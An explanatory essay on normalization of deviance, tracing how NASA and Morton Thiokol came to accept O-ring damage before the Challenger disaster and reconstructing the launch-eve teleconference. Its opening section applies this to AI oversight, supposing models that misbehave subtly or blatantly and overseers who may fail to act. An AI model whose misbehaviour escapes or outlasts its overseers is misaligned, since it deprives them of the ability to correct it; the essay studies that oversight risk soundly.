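# Visible warning signs dismissed before disasters, and the normalization of deviance

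## What normalization of deviance means, and the steps from warning sign to decision

Normalization of deviance is the process by which an organization gradually comes to accept a departure from its own standard because nothing bad has followed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996, enlarged edition 2015), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The O-rings, rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, had failed. Engineers at NASA and its contractor had been finding damage on those seals for years and had kept approving flights. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 33 studies that found normalization of deviance in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, and argues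 that AI companies face the same dynamics.

Normalization of deviance is relevant to the oversight of AI. Suppose a developer doubts that its staff could spot subtle misbehaviour in a model, and so relies on them to catch only blatant failures, meaning misbehaviour that an ordinary overseer would recognise as wrong on seeing it. This plan assumes that the developer will act once somebody has seen the failure. That assumption needs checking, because before several well-documented disasters the people in charge had seen the fault, discussed it and carried on.

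### Four steps, multiplied

Engineers use the word anomaly for an observed result that the design or the rules did not allow for. An anomaly that someone saw before a disaster, and that pointed to its cause, is a warning sign. To prevent a disaster, someone must notice the warning sign and report it to people with the power to decide. Those people must then judge it serious and stop the work, which takes time and costs money even when everybody agrees about the danger.

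Each step depends on the ones before it, so the chances multiply. Take some purely illustrative figures: a 0.95 chance that someone notices the fault, a 0.8 chance that the news then reaches the deciders, a 0.7 chance that they judge it serious, and a 0.7 chance that, having done so, they stop. The product is

0.95 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.37.

No single step looks alarming, yet only about 37% of visible faults lead to a stop. If overseers noticed every fault, the figure would rise only to 39%. Raising the probability of each of the last two steps to 0.9 instead would bring it to 62%.

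A real fault usually appears more than once, but repeated appearances give less protection if people take the fault less seriously each time they accept it without harm. If each occurrence gave the organization a fresh 37% chance of stopping, five occurrences would bring the total to about 90%. If the chance that people judge the fault serious instead halved each time they accepted it without harm, the total after five would be about 57%, and further occurrences would never raise it above 58%. The halving is only illustrative, but Vaughan's research gives a reason to expect a similar decline.

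### The cycle

Vaughan worked through the paper trail of the booster rockets from 1977 to 1985, launch by launch, using more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents at the National Archives. In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), an essay on how she reached her conclusions, she describes a sequence of five steps that kept repeating:

1. After a flight, engineers find a signal of potential danger.
2. NASA officially acknowledges the danger.
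3. Engineers and managers review the evidence.
4. NASA officially accepts the risk.
5. The shuttle launches.

Then the shuttle comes back, engineers inspect it, and the sequence starts again.

The review between the warning sign and the decision involved real engineering. Vaughan explains in her chapter of NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) that when the first damage appeared, the engineers calculated how much the part could withstand and found that the damage was well within that limit. But accepting it created a problem for later reviews, because the design specification had allowed no such damage. Once NASA had accepted some and the next flight had succeeded, the accepted amount became the precedent, and the engineers measured the next case against it.

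In an invented example, a specification allows no wear on a seal. Inspectors find one millimetre of wear after the first flight, and their managers accept it after some analysis. On each later flight the wear is a tenth greater than on the flight before, and each time the reviewers compare the new figure with the last one and decide it isn't much worse. By the ninth flight the wear has more than doubled, though nobody has approved an increase of more than a tenth over the previous flight. If the reviewers had compared each figure with the specification, they would have found that the seal failed it on all nine flights.

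Vaughan regards the first acceptance of an anomaly as the critical decision. In *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (1997), an article for people who fight forest fires, she quotes a manager who told her it was like losing your virginity: "You can't go back." Each later decision looked correct and unremarkable on its own, and the people making them saw only afterwards that they had all led in the same direction.

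Revising a standard is sometimes reasonable. Engineers building something unprecedented will get results that the specification did not foresee, and some will be harmless. Shuttles came back from every mission with unexpected damage to many parts, so an anomaly by itself told the engineers little. Revision goes wrong when an organization accepts a safe return in place of an explanation, or when nobody checks the accumulated change against the original standard.

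The order in which the evidence arrived made that check less likely. When several clean flights followed a damaged one, the engineers concluded that their repair had worked. When damage appeared under freak conditions, they blamed the conditions and did not expect it to recur. When damage began to appear on every flight, they took the regularity as confirmation that they understood the part. Vaughan calls these signals mixed, weak and routine, respectively. In her account, engineers could become less alarmed by a fault as it became more frequent. The halving in the arithmetic above roughly represents this effect.

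### Why nobody interrupted it

The cycle explains how the engineers came to accept more and more damage, but not why they did not pause to investigate properly, or why the several bodies responsible for safety did not make them do so.

Part of the answer is production pressure, the push from schedule, budget or competition to keep going. NASA had won Congress's support for the shuttle by promising that it would largely pay for itself, partly by carrying commercial satellites, so its funding came to depend on meeting the launch schedule. People can feel this pressure without being given an order. An engineer told government investigators that staff did not need telling how much the schedule mattered, because they could see their colleagues giving up evenings and weekends. Production pressure also affects what people pay attention to. The manager of the booster project told Vaughan that he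 had spent far more of his day on parachutes than on O-rings. When a parachute failed, a reusable booster sank, which was expensive, whereas O-ring erosion had no serious economic consequences.

Production pressure can also shift the burden of proof from those who want to proceed to those who want to stop. After the fourth flight, NASA declared the shuttle "operational", as though the test period were over. Vaughan writes that from then on, if booster engineers had strong quantitative evidence that the hardware was safe, they could not hold up the schedule to find out why it was behaving as it did. Barkett and colleagues say more bluntly that NASA had once required proof that a flight was safe, but now people urging caution had to prove it was unsafe. They think the same reversal has taken place at the leading AI companies. That is plausible, but their evidence is weaker than Vaughan's, which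 included a decade of internal risk assessments. They rely on published work on competition between the companies and on the public departures of safety researchers.

The second part of the answer is what Vaughan calls structural secrecy, in which division of labour and reporting lines cause safety information to be lost without anyone hiding it. Her example is the Flight Readiness Review, a four-level procedure in which NASA's specialists were supposed to challenge one another's risk assessments before each launch. At the lowest level, engineers brought thick packages of charts and argued for a day. At the top level, they had two pages and ten minutes. The presentation no longer included the doubts and contradictory data, although everyone had passed on what the procedure required.

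NASA's safety offices were no better placed. Vaughan points out in *System Effects* that the internal safety organization drew its money and authority from the agency it was supposed to check, and could not run its own tests. An outside panel had more independence, but it inspected only occasionally and heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers had already classed it as serious. Everyone at the agency knew all this time that the O-rings were being damaged, but the reports did not convey how much it mattered. In terms of the four steps, a report can reach the right person without giving that person a reason to worry.

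### Mistake or gamble

A simpler explanation is that the managers knew they were taking a chance. Sociologists call this the "amoral calculator" account. Managers weigh the danger against the consequences of delay, decide that delay would be worse, and knowingly break the safety rules. Vaughan expected to find this when she began her research. She had been looking for a case of misconduct by an organization not run for profit, and the Presidential Commission's report on the accident seemed to offer one. She told Columbia Magazine in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that it looked like "amoral, calculating managers who threw caution to the wind".

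After more than a year's work, Vaughan gave up the idea that NASA's managers had broken the rules. She had closely studied the three most controversial alleged violations and found that the managers had followed NASA's rules in each case. She also found an innocent explanation for the phrase "acceptable risk". Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, was astonished to find it on the booster charts and compared the launches to Russian roulette. The Commission had retrieved only the booster charts, but Vaughan found the same phrase on charts for other parts of the shuttle. Under a 1981 NASA document, engineers had to decide before each flight whether the risks they could not remove were acceptable, so the phrase meant that this review had taken place. This evidence supports the managers' honesty more than their judgement, and Vaughan does not claim otherwise. She calls the outcome a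 "mistake, not misconduct".

The two accounts place the failure at different steps. An amoral calculator judges the sign serious but continues anyway. In an organization that has normalized the fault, people no longer judge it serious, so they rarely consider stopping. In support of the normalization account, Vaughan notes that NASA halted flights for other faults it regarded as clear threats to the shuttle.

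The remedies therefore differ. Penalties and stricter enforcement might restrain a gambler, who knows he is taking a risk. They have much less effect on someone who has followed every procedure and believes the system is safe, which is why Barkett and colleagues doubt that adding rules will be enough for AI developers. An organization may contain both sorts of people, and the same manager may drift for years and then gamble one night. Vaughan's reading of the final Challenger decision in particular remains open to dispute. Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who argued hardest against the launch, complained to her that she had made the participants "sound like puppets".

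### Signs people saw, and hazards nobody could see

Vaughan was building on earlier work by the British sociologist Barry Turner. In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), Turner divided the course of a disaster into stages, including the "incubation period", which later writers took up most. During this stage, events that contradict what everyone believes about the hazard pile up without anyone grasping their significance, until an incident triggers the disaster. The review article *Barry Turner* lists the reasons he gave for this failure. People hold rigid beliefs, focus on a conspicuous problem that hides a larger one, dismiss complaints from outsiders, and are reluctant to fear the worst. Information also gets lost in complicated organizations, and precautions fall out of date. Vaughan thinks his real breakthrough was showing that disasters develop slowly. She finds this hopeful, because a long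 incubation gives people more chances to intervene.

Turner's definition covers both events that nobody perceived and events that people perceived but misread. The O-ring damage belongs to the second group, because engineers found and recorded it but got its meaning wrong. Nobody could have recognised some other hazards beforehand. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, uses the 1988 fuselage failure of Aloha Airlines Flight 243 to challenge the assumption that every technological failure stems from an error and was in principle foreseeable. He proposes the term "epistemic accident" for the exceptions. In such a case the chance of noticing is zero, so the whole product is zero, and no improvement in reporting or judgement would have changed the outcome.

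Only warning signs that people saw and discounted can test a plan that relies on blatant failures as warnings. Hindsight makes these signs hard to identify, because after an accident almost any old memo can look like a warning. The safest evidence is what people wrote before the event, which can show whether they recorded the anomaly, whether they connected it with the part that later failed, and what reason they gave for going on.

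Charles Perrow, another sociologist of accidents, pointed out a limit of even good records of this kind. Investigators examine the systems that failed and leave out those with the same characteristics that did not. Barkett and colleagues accept that their own case studies have this limit, and offer them as evidence of how the drift works, not how often it ends in failure. Disaster files can therefore show which of the four steps failed in a particular case, but nobody can derive a figure like 0.7 from them.

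## How O-ring damage became an accepted risk, 1977 to 1985

Workers at the launch site assembled each shuttle booster's motor from four steel segments packed with solid fuel. The segments met at field joints, and the failure of one of these joints destroyed Challenger. In its 1986 report, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the fault in the joints back to 1977, more than three years before the shuttle first flew.

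### The joint and its two rings

The bottom rim of each booster segment, called the tang, fit into a U-shaped channel, called the clevis, on top of the segment below. Two rubber O-rings, each 0.280 inches (7 mm) thick, sat in grooves in the clevis and ran around the booster. The primary ring had to hold in the hot gas, and the secondary ring was a backup. Putty filled the space between the segments on the fuel side to protect the rings from heat. The joint between the nozzle and the motor case also had a primary and a secondary ring.

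The rings relied on the motor's pressure to seal. According to the Commission, the rising pressure at ignition was meant to push the putty outwards like a piston, compressing the air in front of the primary ring and forcing the ring into the gap between tang and clevis. If the primary ring failed to seal, the gas would reach the secondary ring and force it into the gap instead. The seal had to form within a fraction of a second, because the gap widened as the pressure rose and was fully open after about 0.6 seconds. If the ring moved too late, gas could blow past it.

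The O-rings were not designed to erode, that is, to lose rubber to hot gas. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which made the motors, expected the gas to touch the rings.

Thiokol had based the joint on that of the Titan III, an Air Force rocket with an excellent record and only one O-ring per joint. That record was less reassuring than it looked, because the insulation of the Titan's segments fitted tightly together and shielded the ring, whereas the shuttle's rings bore most of the pressure with only putty in front of them. Making room for a second ring had also required a longer tang, which bent more easily.

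### Objections before the first flight

In 1977 engineers tested the strength of a steel motor case by filling it with water and raising the pressure to about one and a half times that of a firing motor. The steel was strong enough, but the tang and the inner wall of the clevis bent away from each other. Thiokol's analysis had predicted that pressure would close the gap between them. Instead, the gap opened by as much as 0.052 inches. This movement, which engineers called joint rotation, reduced the pressure on the primary ring, and in later tests it left the secondary ring out of contact with the metal it had to seal against.

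Thiokol's engineers doubted that rotation would cause significant trouble and scheduled no tests to check. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, disagreed. One of them, Leon Ray, reported in October 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable" and recommended a new tang. He then drafted two memos. His branch chief, John Miller, signed them and sent them to his own superior in January 1978 and January 1979. The first memo warned of "hot gas leaks and resulting catastrophic failure". The Commission found no reply to either, and apparently nobody sent copies to Thiokol. Ray also took the test data to two O-ring manufacturers. Staff at one thought the ring was doing more than it was designed to do and suggested a different type of seal.

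NASA kept the design. Ray had noticed and reported the fault, but his managers neither answered his argument nor acted on it. In 1980 a review committee asked for full-scale tests of the joint. NASA replied that the tests already done or planned were enough, and the committee approved the motor that September.

Two months later NASA put the joint in category 1R on its list of critical parts. The 1 meant a failure could destroy the shuttle or kill its crew, and the R meant the part was redundant, because the secondary ring could take over from the primary. But according to the same entry, nobody knew whether the secondary ring would still seal once the motor reached about 40% of its maximum expected pressure. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme at the time of the accident, told the Commission that he would have read this wording as category 1, without the R.

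### First erosion, and the loss of the backup

After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that hot gas had eroded the primary O-ring of a field joint to a depth of 0.053 inches. No deeper erosion occurred in a field joint until Challenger's last flight. Thiokol's engineers blamed small holes in the putty, which had let a jet of gas strike one spot on the ring. Later evidence supported this explanation, and a U.S. House committee report on the accident noted that erosion had repeatedly lined up with such holes.

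According to the Presidential Commission's appendix *Flight Readiness Review Treatment of O-ring Problems*, nobody presented the O-ring damage, or the engineers' calculation that the ring could withstand it, at the next Flight Readiness Review. Marshall's staff also did not record the erosion in their problem-tracking system. The departure from the design therefore passed without a formal ruling that it was acceptable.

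In 1982 further tests persuaded Marshall's managers that joint rotation could disable the secondary ring, as Ray had been telling them for about five years. In December they removed the R, for "redundant", from the joint's criticality rating. The new entry gave the effect of a leak as "Loss of mission, vehicle and crew". The joint no longer met NASA's requirement that such a system survive a single failure, so NASA issued a waiver, a formal decision to proceed although a requirement is not met. Michael Weeks, a senior official at headquarters, approved it on 28 March 1983, a week before the sixth flight. Two other officials said that the purpose was to let that flight go ahead. Weeks denied this, and told the Commission that people had thought the booster "one of the least worrisome things we had in the program".

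The waiver rested on managers' beliefs that the secondary ring would still work unless the parts fit together unusually badly, and that they would not need it. Glynn Lunney, a former manager of the shuttle programme, told the Commission that he could not rely on the secondary ring, but that "we would expect the primary O-ring to always be there." Under the new standard, one ring was enough in a joint designed for two, even though gas had already damaged a primary ring on the second flight.

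NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, said after the accident that he would have insisted on an immediate design change if he had known about the lost redundancy in 1982. Ray had recommended a redesign before any shuttle had flown, so the idea did not depend on hindsight, although such a claim is easy to make after the accident.

### A limit for erosion

The tenth flight, in February 1984, came back with erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint, and this time Thiokol filed a problem report. Its engineers calculated that erosion could go no deeper than 0.090 inches, and they had tested a ring with 0.095 inches of simulated erosion that sealed at about three times the motor's pressure. Because the tested erosion was deeper than the calculated maximum, Marshall recorded in March that the damage was not a constraint on future launches. The permitted erosion had gone from zero to 0.090 inches,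 almost a third of the ring's thickness.

Keith Coates at Marshall thought Thiokol's plan for resolving the problem was "very weak." George Morefield, chief engineer of another booster contractor, pointed out that if the gas burned through the primary ring, it would damage the secondary ring in the same way. He thought the shuttle's joint was more likely to fail than the Titan's. Headquarters asked for a formal review of the joints but did not delay the next flight for it. Marshall gave its final response in August 1985, nine flights later.

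Meanwhile, a safety test was making the erosion more frequent. After assembling a joint, workers pumped air into the space between the two rings to check for leaks. At low pressure the putty could hide a leak in the primary ring, so NASA raised the test pressure in stages from 50 pounds per square inch (psi) to 200. The higher pressure blew more holes in the putty, and hot gas could later reach the rings through them. In nozzle joints, the share of flights with O-ring damage rose from 12% at 50 psi to 88% at 200. Mulloy, the booster project manager, agreed under questioning that the test could cause the problem he was trying to control, and that this had concerned him. He and Thiokol had kept the higher pressure because they wanted proof that the rings were sealing.

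### What the safety margin measured

The difference between the calculated maximum erosion and the test result was 0.005 inches, a margin of about 5%. Mulloy gave the Commission a larger margin, a factor of about two and a half, by comparing the worst erosion so far in a field joint, 0.053 inches, with the 0.125 inches that a ring had survived in tests. That ratio is reassuring only if the next flight will be no worse than the previous ones. The 5% margin depends instead on the calculated maximum being right.

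In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, Feynman explained why the erosion calculation did not deserve so much trust. It relied on a curve fitted to data for a similar material, and some of the measured values were twice those on the curve. With that much scatter, a ring predicted to erode by 0.090 inches could actually erode by 0.180. In tests, rings had failed when cut about halfway through, to a depth of 0.140 inches.

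He also objected to how officials used the term "safety factor". A bridge may be built to carry three times its expected load, to allow for unforeseen loads or flaws in the material. If the expected load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the bridge does not have a safety factor of three, even if it is still standing, because the beam should not have cracked at all. Erosion likewise showed that the rings were facing conditions their designers had not foreseen, and officials could not tell from the rubber left after a flight how much worse those conditions might get.

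A margin on unplanned damage can still be useful if engineers know what limits the damage, because they can then reasonably conclude that a part will survive it. Mulloy told the Commission that the jet of gas burned the ring only while filling the small space in front of it, which limited how much rubber it could remove. But he acknowledged that the 0.090-inch maximum applied only "if the primary O-ring seals". If the ring did not seal, the gas also had to fill the space beyond it, so the jet lasted longer. The margin therefore assumed that the ring would seal, which was what most needed to be proved.

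### The primary ring stops sealing

On 24 January 1985 the fifteenth flight launched with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C), the coldest of any launch until then. Although the deepest erosion, 0.038 inches, was less than on the second flight, gas had blown past the primary rings of two field joints before they sealed. In one joint, the gas had blackened the grease behind the primary ring almost a third of the way round the booster and, for the first time, heated a secondary ring. Boisjoly, who examined the damage for Thiokol, described a "race" over whether the ring would seal before it burned away.

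Mulloy urgently requested a full account of the O-ring history, and Thiokol gave him a detailed briefing on 8 February. It included the first suggestion that cold had contributed to the damage, a suspicion raised again on the night before Challenger's launch. Thiokol concluded that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable", partly on the grounds that the secondary ring would work even if it eroded.

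This contradicted the 1983 waiver, in which NASA had accepted an unreliable secondary ring because it expected the primary to seal. Now Thiokol was accepting damage to the primary ring partly because it expected the secondary to seal. Either argument might have been defensible alone, but each depended on the ring that the other treated as unreliable. Few senior officials had the chance to notice. A February briefing had run to 18 pages, but the Commission found that Mulloy showed only two charts on the damage at the top-level review on 21 February. The resolution was "acceptable risk because of limited exposure and redundancy".

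On the seventeenth flight, in April 1985, the damage was worse, this time in a nozzle joint. Nobody knew until 25 June, when Thiokol's staff in Utah took the nozzle apart, and by then another shuttle had flown. The primary ring had eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and had apparently never sealed. The secondary ring had held, but gas had also eroded it by 0.032 inches. Mulloy called it an event that "we certainly did not understand".

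### The launch constraint

Marshall responded in July 1985 with a launch constraint. Under Marshall's rules, a problem this serious blocked launches until engineers had resolved it or had sufficient reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy, who imposed the constraint, then waived it for every later flight. The Commission counted six consecutive waivers before Challenger's last mission.

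His technical argument was that the failed ring had been faulty from the start. Workers had tested that nozzle joint at only 100 psi, so the putty could have hidden a ring that was never capable of sealing. From then on, they would test every nozzle joint at 200 psi, as they already did with field joints. The explanation was plausible, but workers had already used the 200 psi test on both nozzle joints of the eighteenth flight, in June, and gas still blew past the primary rings in both. The Commission found no mention of that damage in any Flight Readiness Review.

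Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked Mulloy why he had not put a constraint on the field joints as well. The same kind of analysis had set the erosion limit for both the field and nozzle joints, and damage to the nozzle joint had just shown that the analysis was wrong. Mulloy said he hadn't really thought about it and was answering on the spot. He then explained that on the field joints they had seen the primary ring erode but still seal.

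He told the Commission that a launch constraint meant he had to check whether the latest damage was "within our experience base" and whether the earlier reasons for accepting it still held. Marshall's written rule required grounds to believe that the problem would not happen on the next flight, but in practice reviewers could let a flight proceed because similar damage had happened before. NASA also required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next management level, but managers at that level and at headquarters apparently never knew about this one.

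### Boisjoly's memo and the Washington briefing

The failed nozzle ring changed Boisjoly's assessment of the field joints. In a memo of 31 July, *SRM O-Ring Erosion/Potential Failure Criticality*, Boisjoly (1985) told Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, that the company had been wrong to "fly without fear of failure" while it gradually looked for a solution. If a primary ring in a field joint failed to seal in the same way, he wrote, it would be a "jump ball", or toss-up, whether the joint held, because the secondary ring could not move fast enough to follow the opening gap. If the joint failed, he warned, people would die, which he called "a catastrophe of the highest order".

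Boisjoly recommended a dedicated team to solve the problem, with the field joint as its first priority. He feared that without one, NASA could lose a flight and the launch pad with it. The memo was clear, and it went to someone with real authority. But he was asking for people to work on a repair, which Thiokol could provide without stopping the flights.

On 19 August managers from Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters in Washington. They went through every known case of erosion and said that the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint was "most critical". They recommended speeding up the work to eliminate erosion, but concluded that it was "safe to continue flying existing design" provided that the joints passed the 200 psi leak test, were clean, and squeezed the rings enough. The Commission later judged that this history was detailed enough to require a fix before the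 next flight, which launched eight days after the briefing.

The day after the briefing, Lund set up a task force, noting that a leak at any joint "would be catastrophic". Thiokol soon sent NASA 43 possible designs for the field joint and 20 for the nozzle. One of its supervisors recommended thicker O-rings as a quick way to reduce the risk. But the thicker rings would not suit the joints that Thiokol assembled at its plant, and some people worried that inspectors would confuse two nearly identical sizes.

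By October 1985 the task force was struggling. Bob Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, opened a report with the word "HELP!" and complained that the work was "constantly being delayed by every possible means". He wrote that only eight to ten engineers were committed to it and that people in other departments were resisting. Ebeling thought that Thiokol should not ship any more motors until it had fixed the problem. When the Commission asked whether he had said so, he replied, "Unfortunately, not to the right people." The task force treated the fault as serious, but Thiokol had separated repairing it from deciding whether to fly.

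### Within experience

The table lists every flight up to November 1985 after which inspectors found erosion, with depths from the Commission's appendix. "Gas past" a ring means that soot or hot gas got behind it.

| Flight | Deepest erosion in a field joint (inches) | Deepest erosion in a nozzle joint (inches) | How later readiness reviews treated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd, November 1981 | 0.053 | none | not discussed at the next review |
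| 10th, February 1984 | 0.040 | 0.039 | "acceptable" |
| 11th, April 1984 | heat damage only | 0.034 | discussed only at a lower level |
| 12th, August 1984 | 0.028 | 0.046, gas past the primary ring | "allowable" |
| 15th, January 1985 | 0.038, gas past two primary rings | none, but gas past two primary rings | "acceptable risk" |
| 16th, April 1985 | none | 0.068 | no mention found |
| 17th, April 1985 | none | 0.171, secondary ring also eroded | "closed" |
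| 18th, June 1985 | none | 0.023, gas past two primary rings | no mention found |
| 20th, August 1985 | none | 0.064 | "within experience base" |
| 22nd, October 1985 | none, but gas past two primary rings | 0.075 | "within previously accepted experience" |
| 23rd, November 1985 | none | 0.039, gas past one primary ring | "No 61-B flight anomalies" |

In the field joints, the first case of O-ring erosion was also the deepest, so every later depth fell within previous experience. A reviewer who looked mainly at depth could miss a more worrying change in the kind of damage, as gas began to get past primary rings and then reached the secondary rings.

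In the nozzle joints, later damage looked ordinary compared with the worst case. The erosion in October 1985 was 0.075 inches deep, more than on any flight before the seventeenth, but less than half of the 0.171 inches that NASA had since accepted. In June nobody had understood the 0.171-inch failure, but by autumn it was part of the experience base. On the 23rd flight, code-named 61-B, gas eroded the primary rings in both nozzle joints and got past one of them, but officials at the top-level review heard that there had been no anomalies.

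In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problems in its tracking system, although the repair was far from finished. Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who drafted the case for closing them, listed 17 reasons. When the Commission asked him why he had wanted to close an unsolved problem, he said, "Because I was asked to do it." According to Russell, Marshall's director of engineering wanted old entries off the list. Mulloy testified that he had rejected the request and that staff had marked the problem closed by mistake. They made the entry on 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger's launch, and the O-ring launch constraint did not come up in the mission's Flight Readiness Review.

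## The night before the Challenger launch

On 27 January 1986 high crosswinds forced NASA to postpone that day's launch to 9:38 the next morning. At about 1 p.m. Lawrence Wear, who ran the rocket motor office at Marshall, asked a Thiokol manager whether the company was worried about the cold forecast, given what it had reported after the January 1985 flight. The manager telephoned Utah, and by mid-afternoon Thiokol's engineers were meeting about the forecast. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, William Rogers, reconstructed the following hours from the participants' testimony. All times are Eastern.

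### The forecast

At 2 p.m. NASA's Mission Management Team, which took responsibility for a shuttle two days before launch, heard that the temperature at the pad would stay in the low twenties Fahrenheit (about −5°C) for about 11 hours. The team discussed the drains, the water for the emergency showers and the fire suppression system, but nobody mentioned the O-rings.

Half an hour later Bob Ebeling, the Thiokol manager who had written "HELP!" in October, got the engineers together in Utah. He remembered them as adamant that the forecast was far below both their data and the temperatures for which they had qualified the motor. Ebeling called Allan McDonald, who directed Thiokol's motor project and was at Kennedy Space Center in Florida for the launch. McDonald obtained the detailed forecast of 22°F at about 6 a.m. and 26°F at launch time. He asked the engineers to recommend a minimum launch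 temperature, and insisted that this should be an engineering decision, not a programme management one.

In a first teleconference, at 5:45 p.m., Thiokol's staff suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon. Judson Lovingood, deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle projects office, understood this as a recommendation to delay. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol was only raising questions. Lovingood wanted Marshall's director, William Lucas, to join the next call and someone to alert Arnold Aldrich, the manager of the whole shuttle programme. At 6:30 he telephoned Reinartz to say that they should not launch if Thiokol persisted. Reinartz told the Commission that he himself decided not to take the matter to Aldrich.

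### Thiokol recommends waiting

The main teleconference began at 8:45 p.m. and connected 34 people in Utah, at Marshall in Alabama and at Kennedy. The engineers had put together about 14 charts in a few hours, some handwritten, and the call started before all the charts had arrived by fax.

Boisjoly argued that cold would make the O-rings seal more slowly. Cold hardens the rubber and thickens the grease around it. He compared sealing the joint with cold rubber to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. If the primary ring sealed more slowly, gas might get past it for longer, and the secondary ring could be relied on to take over only during the first 0.17 seconds after ignition, before the joint had opened too far. As evidence, he described the January 1985 flight, the coldest until then, on which gas had blackened the grease in two joints.

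Somebody on the line objected that the October 1985 flight, whose joints had been at 75°F (24°C), had also come back with soot past its primary rings. Boisjoly replied that the soot from the cold flight was blacker and covered more of the joint. When NASA's managers asked him to quantify his concern, he could not. He and his colleague Arnold Thompson had been trying since October to get test data on how fast cold rubber springs back. He could tell them only that the cold was "away from goodness in the current data base".

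Thiokol's past advice weakened his case. His main chart came unchanged from the August briefing in Washington, where the company had said it was safe to keep flying. The Rogers Commission noted that after the cold flight, Thiokol had told Marshall the next flight could behave the same way, but had still accepted the risk.

Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, then recommended against launching until the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer. This was simply the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. Nobody had calculated that the seals would fail at 52°F, and the engineers did not claim to know at what temperature they would.

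### NASA's managers reply

Mulloy, the booster project manager, turned to Joe Kilminster, the Thiokol vice-president from whom he normally took recommendations. Kilminster said he could not recommend launching against his engineers' advice. Mulloy then argued that NASA had been treating the joint as having a single reliable seal since 1982, and that nothing in Thiokol's data showed that this seal would stop working. He could point to two tests in which an O-ring had sealed at 30°F. Sally Ride later asked him whether these tests had used an actual joint. The engineers had instead used a full-size ring and groove in a scaled device, and the coldest test of a complete motor that Mulloy knew of had been at 40°F.

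George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said during the call that he was "appalled", but added that he would not recommend launching over Thiokol's objections. He later told the Commission that he had meant he was appalled by Thiokol's reading of the data.

Newspapers later quoted Mulloy as asking, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" He told the Commission that the quote was out of context and that perhaps only the people in the room at Kennedy had heard it. He explained that the shuttle had flown 24 times without a temperature limit for the joint, that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that with a 53°F limit NASA might have to wait until spring. This was a fair objection to a permanent rule but a poor argument for launching the next morning, because none of those 24 flights had been colder than 53°F.

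By 10:30 p.m. the warning had passed through all four steps: the engineers had noticed the danger, they had reported it, their vice-president had judged it serious, and Thiokol could stop the launch by repeating its advice, because Hardy had promised not to overrule the contractor. Kilminster asked for five minutes off the call.

### The caucus

The caucus was meant to take five minutes but lasted about 30. Around ten engineers sat with four managers, the most senior being Jerry Mason, who ran Thiokol's operations in Utah. According to Boisjoly, Mason opened by saying that they needed to make a management decision. Thompson walked up to the managers with a notepad and sketched the joint again, then stopped when he saw he was not getting through. Boisjoly tried to persuade them with photographs of the soot and gave up too. Mason then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his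 management hat. The four managers decided among themselves. Boisjoly said that nobody polled the engineers, and that no engineer had spoken in favour of launching before or after the caucus.

Mason and Lund remembered a calm technical discussion. Mason emphasized a test in which a ring had sealed with 0.125 inches of rubber cut out of it. The managers concluded that the primary ring could survive three times the worst erosion seen so far, and that the secondary ring would seal if the primary did not.

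Neither reason addressed Boisjoly's argument. Extra rubber does not help if the ring moves too late to seal the joint, and NASA had officially treated the secondary ring as unreliable for three years. Mulloy's own comparison also gave a factor of only about two and a half, not three.

At about 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line. He acknowledged that the cold was a concern, called the data inconclusive and recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody answered. Boisjoly explained afterwards that he had given his opinion and accepted that managers could overrule an engineer. Ebeling had not confronted the managers. Ten years later he said on television that he should have done more, according to the Online Ethics Center.

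McDonald, at Kennedy, kept arguing with the NASA managers during and after the caucus. He said he could see why they objected to 53°F, but he understood that Thiokol had qualified the motor only down to 40°F, and he could not see how NASA could accept a recommendation to fly below that. This argument did not depend on any trend in the damage. Mulloy answered that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was still 55°F. McDonald called this "asinine". The propellant insulates itself so well that several hours at 100 below zero would lower its average temperature by only a few degrees, so a limit on that average could not protect the seals. He warned that he would not want to defend the launch before a board of inquiry. The managers told him that the decision was not his concern and that they would pass on his points as advice.

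Mulloy and Hardy testified that just before the caucus, McDonald had also urged Kilminster to consider Hardy's point that the secondary ring would be in position to seal. Hardy took this as support for launching. McDonald's later objections don't rule out the remark, but they are hard to reconcile with Hardy's interpretation of it.

### Who had to prove what

Boisjoly told the Commission that the managers' comments had put the engineers in the position of proving that the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove that it was safe. Lund, who had changed his vote, also said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He said that Thiokol had always had to defend its readiness to fly in its earlier dealings with Marshall, and he realised only days later that the roles had switched.

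Feynman pointed out that the engineers could not have met such a standard. Five of Challenger's six field joints did not fail, so the engineers could not have proved that the cold would make every seal fail. They could have shown only that it raised the risk.

There was too little data to know how the joint would behave at 30°F, so the decision depended on who had the burden of proof. The launch would have to wait if NASA needed evidence that the joint was safe, but could go ahead if Thiokol needed evidence that it would fail. The decision could therefore change without anyone learning anything new about the seals.

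Hardy said the questions that evening had been penetrating, but no more so than in many earlier readiness discussions. He and Lund may both have been right. Hard questioning protects the crew when a contractor claims that its hardware is ready, but Marshall's managers were now questioning a recommendation to wait, which protected the schedule instead.

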